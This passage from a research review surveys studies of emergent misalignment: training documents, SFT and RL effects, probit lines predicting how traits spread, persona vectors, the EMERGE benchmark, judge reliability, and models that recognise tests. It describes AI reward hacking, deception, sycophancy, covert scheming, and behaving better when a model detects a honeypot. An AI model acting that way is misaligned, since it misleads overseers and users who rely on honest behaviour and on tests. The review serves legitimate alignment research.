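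The same thing happened on the email-agent tests, where the documents only partly protected against misaligned chats. For Qwen2.5 trained with documents, replacing 2% of the aligned chats with misaligned ones raised the misalignment rate from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% raised it to 67%, about the model's starting rate. Without documents, the rate reached 65% with only 2% replaced.

### Reinforcement learning, with and without safety tasks

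Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding. This difference could explain why Anthropic's effect lasted and OpenAI's faded, but it doesn't explain why both Anthropic and Li et al. saw large gains before any RL.

Baines and colleagues compared SFT and RL on the same shipping tasks, using a Gemma 4 model and only cases where both rules agree. After SFT, the model with charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than the control. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. In runs with written reasoning, the model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. RL can therefore weaken the effect of documents even when its rewards do not contradict them.

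Rewards that conflict with the documents are a harder test. Jose and Stastny hoped that documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good conduct would work like an inoculation prompt. They trained a Llama model on about 200 million tokens of these documents, then ran RL on coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. The model endorsed the documents' view of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of every model that had learned to cheat without training on the documents. Tice and colleagues also report that their aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

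Jose and Stastny used documents to connect reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* fits this view, since an invented word has no earlier associations. Its documents, about 300 million tokens in total, described the word as a marker for contexts where unsafe behaviour is allowed. After finetuning on risky advice, a 120-billion-parameter model was misaligned in 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model with the same training prompts but no documents. The method did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

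### Salience of the subject

OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI misconduct make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. A model that has a clear idea of deception or sabotage might then learn more easily during RL to avoid them. This would explain why both kinds of document sometimes improved chat scores. It also fits Tice and colleagues' finding that, after chat training, the model trained with misaligned documents did better than the unfiltered one.

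Salience can't be the whole explanation. In the study by Tice and colleagues, aligned documents worked better than misaligned ones both before and after chat training, and removing text about AI lowered misalignment in the base model. In the cheese experiment, the two models learned different values although both were trained on documents about the same preferences. Salience could explain more of the results in Anthropic's experiments, because they include no comparison with stories about badly behaved AIs.

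### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The positive and negative studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot show which difference matters. A single experiment could start from one base model and use four sets of documents of equal size: neutral texts, scenarios with aligned AIs, the same scenarios with misaligned AIs, and constitution documents with stories. Half the models would then have general chats and half would have chats that show the intended character. Within each half, RL would cover only reasoning tasks for some models and would include safety tasks for the others. This gives 16 combinations, each of which would need several runs and all three of OpenAI's kinds of test. The explanations predict different results:

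| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Content | Constitution documents and stories help more than aligned scenarios when later training is the same |
| Chat training | Documents help much more when the later chats show the intended character |
| Safety RL | The benefit of good documents lasts only when RL includes safety tasks |
| Salience | Aligned and misaligned scenarios help about equally, and both help more than neutral texts |

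More than one of these could be true. If the full experiment is too expensive, OpenAI could repeat its original runs once with constitution documents in place of the scenarios and once with safety tasks added to RL. Each repeat would show whether the agentic results depend on that change.

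## Predicting generalisation and checking the tests

Training several models on each dataset and testing them in every setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for measurements that need less of it to predict how a finetuned model will behave outside its training domain. Because these predictions rely on the same judges and test questions as the experiments, faults in the tests also affect the predictions.

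### A line that links two rates

Mukherjee and colleagues finetuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that either gave unsafe advice or sycophantically agreed with a user's mistaken belief. Each training set covered a single domain, such as medicine. The researchers measured how often the trained trait appeared in that domain and in others, such as cooking or home repairs. They varied the learning rate and other settings to produce versions of each model that ranged from almost unchanged to showing the trait in nearly every answer.

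For each pair of domains, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the trait's rate in the training domain, p_out is its rate in the other domain, and α and β are the intercept and slope. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. This spreads out the rates near 0% and 100%, which would otherwise be squeezed together.

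Suppose the invented refusal assistant has learned to accuse users of being criminals, and that the line from email break-ins to fraud has an intercept of −0.3 and a slope of 0.8. If the assistant accuses 50% of users who ask about email break-ins, the line predicts that it will accuse 38% of those who ask about fraud, since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ(−0.3) = 0.38. The table also gives predictions for other rates and for a shallower slope with the same intercept.

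| Rate in the training domain | Predicted rate outside, slope 0.8 | Predicted rate outside, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 84% | 69% | 54% |
| 95% | 85% | 64% |

A shallower slope means less spread once the model has learned the habit well, but not when the habit is rare. Real lines also differ in their intercepts, so a developer needs to know both the slope and the intercept.

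In 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation in the transformed outside rate (R² ≥ 0.9). The fit is probably this close partly because the learning rates spanned six orders of magnitude, so some models barely changed and others changed completely. A line through such widely spread results will usually fit well.

Predicting a new model is a harder test. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, this time for 18 pairs of domains. Here R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the fifth model's average, and negative for worse ones. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, but 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice gave negative values. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the others had slopes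 between 0.39 and 0.66.

The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 20% rate from a 60% rate, but not to rule out a failure that occurs once in a hundred conversations.

### Learning a trait and spreading it

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) mostly moved models along the same line. So did changing the size of the dataset, although the researchers varied it only from 2,048 to 6,144 examples and only in one model. By adjusting these settings, they could reduce a trait's spread only by teaching the model less of it.

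Zhang and colleagues also found that, in most of their runs, misalignment outside the training domain grew as the training loss on the flawed answers fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice to see whether any would let a model learn the advice equally well but stay better aligned on other subjects. None had a meaningful advantage, and the apparent differences shrank with more test samples.

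Training only some of a model's layers did change the slope. A language model passes its input through its layers in order, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained three neighbouring layers at a time. For unsafe advice, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. They also compared pairs of runs whose rates in the training domain differed by at most two points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate outside that domain by a median of 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points when both runs showed the trait in at least half of their in-domain answers.

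For sycophancy, the choice of layers to train made little difference, and the trait was about as common outside the training domain as inside it. Training late layers may also limit useful generalisation. In a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, updating later layers gave shallower slopes for accuracy in other domains and languages. A developer who wants careful refusals to generalise would have little reason to train this way.

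### What the line implies for a dataset

If this linear relationship holds, improving a good habit in the training domain should improve it elsewhere too, even without new kinds of prompt. The usual training settings will not confine an unwanted habit to the training domain, so a developer has to make it rarer there, for instance by removing the answers that show it.

The line can't help with a setting the developer hasn't thought of, because someone has to test several models in both domains to find α and β. Once those are known, testing later models in the training domain alone may be enough. For the invented assistant, someone would first have to measure refusals during tool use, which would already reveal the gap.

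The study also leaves open the main question about coverage, because each training set came from one domain and all the prompts asked for advice. Adding a second domain might change the line or only move models along it. An experiment could test this by spreading a fixed number of examples over one, two or four domains and measuring the trait in a fifth domain. Changing the task might matter more than changing the domain, as it did in Askin and colleagues' domain-by-task grid, but nobody has fitted lines between tasks.

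### The same line in image classification

The idea comes from Miller and colleagues (2021), who compared image classifiers' accuracy on test sets that resembled their training data with their accuracy on shifted ones. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the two accuracies fell on a line when plotted on a probit scale, and the line often stayed the same across architectures, training times and dataset sizes, though pretraining could change it. Later work estimated accuracy on shifted data from how often different models agreed, which required no labels from the new domain.

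Noise can break this relation. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2025), which Mukherjee and colleagues cite, describes the reverse case, where classifiers with higher accuracy in the training domain have lower accuracy outside it.

Wrong labels could cause such a reversal in the refusal data, for example. Suppose a few harmful requests in the dataset have helpful answers by mistake. No sensible rule fits these examples, so a model can learn them only by memorising incidental details, such as an unusual greeting. If the greeting is rare in requests about email, the model's accuracy on those requests hardly suffers and may even keep rising as it trains on the correct examples. But the model will make many mistakes on requests about fraud if the greeting is common there. A developer who chose the model with the best score on email would then have one that performs badly on fraud.

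The answers in the persona experiments showed the trait consistently, so it is uncertain whether the line would hold for the mixture of good and bad answers in most real datasets.

### Predictions from a model's internal activity

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues built a direction of this kind for unsafe advice by taking the average activations over unsafe answers to a set of medical prompts and subtracting the average over safe answers to the same prompts:

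v = mean of h(unsafe answers) − mean of h(safe answers),

where h is the list of activations at one layer.

A developer can apply such a direction to a dataset before training on it. For each prompt, the developer records the activations h(y) on the dataset's answer and h(y′) on the answer that the model would have given anyway. The average of

[h(y) − h(y′)] · v ÷ ‖v‖

shows how far the dataset would pull the model towards the trait. If the average is close to zero, the answers are about as unsafe as the model's own. If it is large and positive, the developer can look for the examples that contribute most. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, earlier work found that shifts towards a persona direction can predict changes in behaviour. The calculation requires a direction for each trait, though, so it can't reveal a trait that nobody thought to look for.

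A direction that brings out a trait also doesn't necessarily explain how training spreads it. Mukherjee and colleagues got the most unsafe advice when they added their direction to a model's activations in the middle layers. With this method, the slope between domains showed no consistent trend from layer to layer, whereas with finetuning it fell steadily towards the later layers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which individual questions a finetuned model would answer badly. Average scores hide large differences between questions: one model's harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99. Before narrow finetuning, they recorded the model's activations for each question, with no answer attached, and measured them along 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear model to predict the scores after finetuning from the squares of these measurements. On questions left out of the fit, it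 explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores, and a test with shuffled scores showed that this was very unlikely to be chance.

So the way a model represents a question before finetuning partly determines how badly it will answer afterwards. This fits the earlier finding that finetuning changes responses less when a prompt's representation is far from the training data. The linear model could save some testing by estimating scores for questions that nobody has asked, but developers cannot yet use it to choose between datasets, because fitting it requires scores from a model that has already been finetuned. Other factors account for the rest of the variation. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the starting model alone determined the scores, all flawed datasets would produce nearly the same scores on each question.

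### Eight questions and one number

Many studies of emergent misalignment still use the original experiment's eight hand-picked questions, sometimes with its 48 pre-registered ones. Domingues and colleagues compared these questions with EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

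The benchmark comes with 49 finetuning dataset files. Of these, 41 come from experiments that reported emergent misalignment, two are controls and six come from related work. The researchers finetuned eight open-weight models on 13 of the 41, which gave 104 finetuned models. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r),

where r is the behaviour's rate before finetuning and r′ is its rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now shows the behaviour every time.

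The eight questions measured the overall amount of change fairly well. The misalignment rate on them had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ, and adding the other 48 questions raised this to 0.90. But the eight questions missed some changes. Averaged over the eight models, finetuning on insecure code and on flawed mathematics both gave a rate of zero on these questions, although the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Finetuning on sycophantic answers and on invented facts led to lower rates on the eight questions than finetuning on wrong financial advice did, yet the average Δ was more than twice as large.

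Two models with the same misalignment rate could also behave quite differently. Of the 1,317 pairs of finetuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. A developer who compares two datasets by a single misalignment rate could therefore miss that one makes the model lie and the other makes it discriminate.

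The deception scores need careful interpretation because most models were already failing many of these items, which pressure a model to deny a fact, and dividing by 1 − r magnifies any further rise. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate rose by about 12 percentage points from 70%, which gives a Δ of about 0.4. The same rise from zero would have given 0.12.

The same data also changed some models far more than others. The average Δ was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Size does not explain the differences, although Turner and colleagues had found that misalignment rises with size within most model families. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to have much effect, so its score may reflect the training method more than the model. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

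### Judges and thresholds

Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cut-offs for coherence and misalignment, from strict to lenient, and the ranking of the eight models hardly changed. Their two judge models ranked the eight identically. On individual responses, the judges agreed with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judges agreed less with a human annotator, with average kappas of 0.59 and 0.60 over the eight behaviours and only 0.30 on weapons. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases for this comparison, which lowers the figures, and each behaviour had only about 22 labelled responses. Because one person labelled them all, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's judgement. Stable rankings show that the judges are consistent, but don't establish that their labels are correct.

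Changing the judge's instructions can affect the results far more than moving a cut-off. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 responses to medical and home-repair questions using two sets of instructions. With their own instructions, the judge checked each response for any of the dangerous kinds of advice listed for its domain. With the original instructions from Betley and colleagues, the judge rated how aligned the response was. The judge classed 25.4% of the responses as unsafe under the first set and 4.3% as misaligned under the second.

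The choice also affects whether the flawed data seem to have any effect. In 11 comparisons, the researchers used questions about home repairs to test models finetuned on good and on bad medical advice.

| Instructions to the judge | How much more often the model trained on bad advice failed |
|---|---|
| Does the answer contain dangerous advice? | 34 to 96 percentage points |
| How aligned is the answer? | −0.3 to 10 percentage points |

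Bad medical advice evidently taught the models to give bad advice about repairs, but it did much less to produce answers that the original judge would call misaligned. A study that reports only one of these rates can therefore make the same dataset look disastrous or nearly harmless, depending on which one. The line relating results in one domain to results in another was more robust, with slopes between 0.56 and 0.70 under every judge tested.

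### Style, ignorance and malice

Some responses get low scores for reasons other than bad character. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026), Hao and Andrews finetuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary public datasets, including ones on customer support, finance, medicine and fiction. Several of the resulting models appeared emergently misaligned when scored by the usual judge.

When Hao and Andrews read the responses, they found that many were something else. The model trained on fiction answered a nervous question about scuba diving with a rambling comic monologue. Models trained to write database queries or other structured output answered ordinary questions in those formats. The customer-support model told a user that it is safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket. Hao and Andrews attribute that answer to a lack of knowledge.

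They argue that a response should count as emergent misalignment only if it shows a generally bad character. By their standard, a model trained on risky financial advice does not show emergent misalignment when it gives such advice in answer to a question about money, or when it steers an open question like "What is your wish?" towards risky investments. EMERGE removes test questions on the same subject as the training data, but this filter would not catch stock tips in the answer to a question about something else.

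To apply their definition, Hao and Andrews described each finetuning dataset to the judge and told it to ignore in-domain answers and habits of style. The misalignment rates fell, with only traces left for finance and fiction. They tested only one small model and checked the new instructions by reading samples. Describing the dataset to the judge may also lead it to overlook real misalignment.

One of the researchers behind the original study replied that its judge already had a special label for answers consisting of irrelevant code. He added that stray responses matter little when a researcher is testing whether emergent misalignment occurs at all, since the researcher can read the worst answers. They matter much more when the researcher wants to show that one model is more misaligned than another, because the difference might come entirely from style.

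The narrow definition can also hide real harm from a developer, because the advice about the socket could kill somebody whether it comes from malice or ignorance. Reporting dangerous answers, odd formats and signs of hostility separately would serve both purposes, and each problem requires different changes to the data.

### Controls that differ in more than the answers

A control dataset isolates the effect of flawed answers only if it has the same prompts as the flawed dataset. In EMERGE, 12 of the 13 flawed datasets have such a control. Models trained on the controls had an average Δ of −0.02, compared with 0.23 for models trained on the flawed answers, which is strong evidence that the answers caused the misalignment.

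Insecure code is the exception, because its usual control, secure code, shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. Ministral-3-14B reached an average Δ of 0.28 after training on the secure code, three times as high as any other control. For that model, some of the harm attributed to insecure code may come from finetuning on code of any kind. The educational control avoids this problem because it uses the same insecure programs.

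Finetuning on good answers can have side effects too. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one pairing each question with its most upvoted answer and the other with its most downvoted. Both datasets made the model more broadly misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Without the upvoted set, one might have attributed the whole effect to poor answers. Votes are only a rough measure of quality, but people wrote the answers, which avoids the hidden traits that text from another model might carry.

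Loss of ability can also look like misalignment. Ministral-3-14B lost almost 7 percentage points on three ability tests, so Domingues and colleagues flag its high misalignment score as partly doubtful. Across all their models, though, loss of ability correlated only weakly with misalignment. Loss of coherence is harder to correct for, because the judge's misalignment rate covers only coherent answers, and Qwen3-8B's share of these fell by 27 percentage points.

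### Tests that models recognise

All these checks assume that a model behaves in use as it does in the test. OpenAI's work on scheming gave a reason for doubt, because its models took more covert actions when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from their reasoning. If a model recognises a test with probability q, and misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it does not, then

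measured rate = q a + (1 − q) b.

Suppose a model recognises 70% of honeypots, never misbehaves in those and misbehaves in 10% of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate is then 3%, while the rate in real use could be 10%. Collecting more honeypots of the same kind would make the 3% more precise without bringing it closer to 10%. The probit line wouldn't help either, because a developer could fit it perfectly to two tests that the model recognises.

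Everyday questions about medicine or home repairs give a model fewer hints that it is being tested than a story about a company that plans to wipe it. The studies of advice are therefore probably less exposed to this problem than the studies of blackmail and sabotage. Wider tests help in both cases. For example, a model that had done better on the honeypots showed no improvement on Anthropic's held-out assessment.

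### Narrow finetuning as a model of practice

Nearly all the models in these studies were finetuned on narrow datasets, in which every example has the same subject or the same flaw. Companies train their assistants on a broad mixture of tasks, which can be expected to give different results for several reasons. With a broad mixture, the loss penalises odd behaviour on most everyday requests, whereas a narrow dataset leaves almost everything outside its subject unconstrained. A narrow dataset also leaves traces of its subject in the model's internal activity, and what the model learns from it may be more fragile and disappear when the context changes.

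The order of training can matter too. Researchers usually add the narrow data at the end, so no later training can correct it. In a company's training, a flawed batch might come early and be followed by millions of good examples.

Narrow experiments are defensible for some uses. They resemble what customers of finetuning services often do, which is to train a model on a few hundred examples about one subject, like the business questions in the study by Graham and colleagues. A company's own finetuning data are also narrow compared with pretraining text. Where researchers understand why an effect occurs, they can judge whether it should carry over. For instance, the calculation for subliminal learning does not depend on how varied the prompts are.

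Researchers can test whether a particular result carries over by mixing the planted examples into ordinary data and training again. When Dubiński and colleagues did this with insecure code, misalignment remained mainly on prompts that resembled the code examples. The narrow experiments had correctly shown that the flaw could spread beyond programming, but they were misleading about where users would encounter it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found broad misalignment after reward hacking in near-production RL, which is further evidence that the effect is not limited to narrow SFT.
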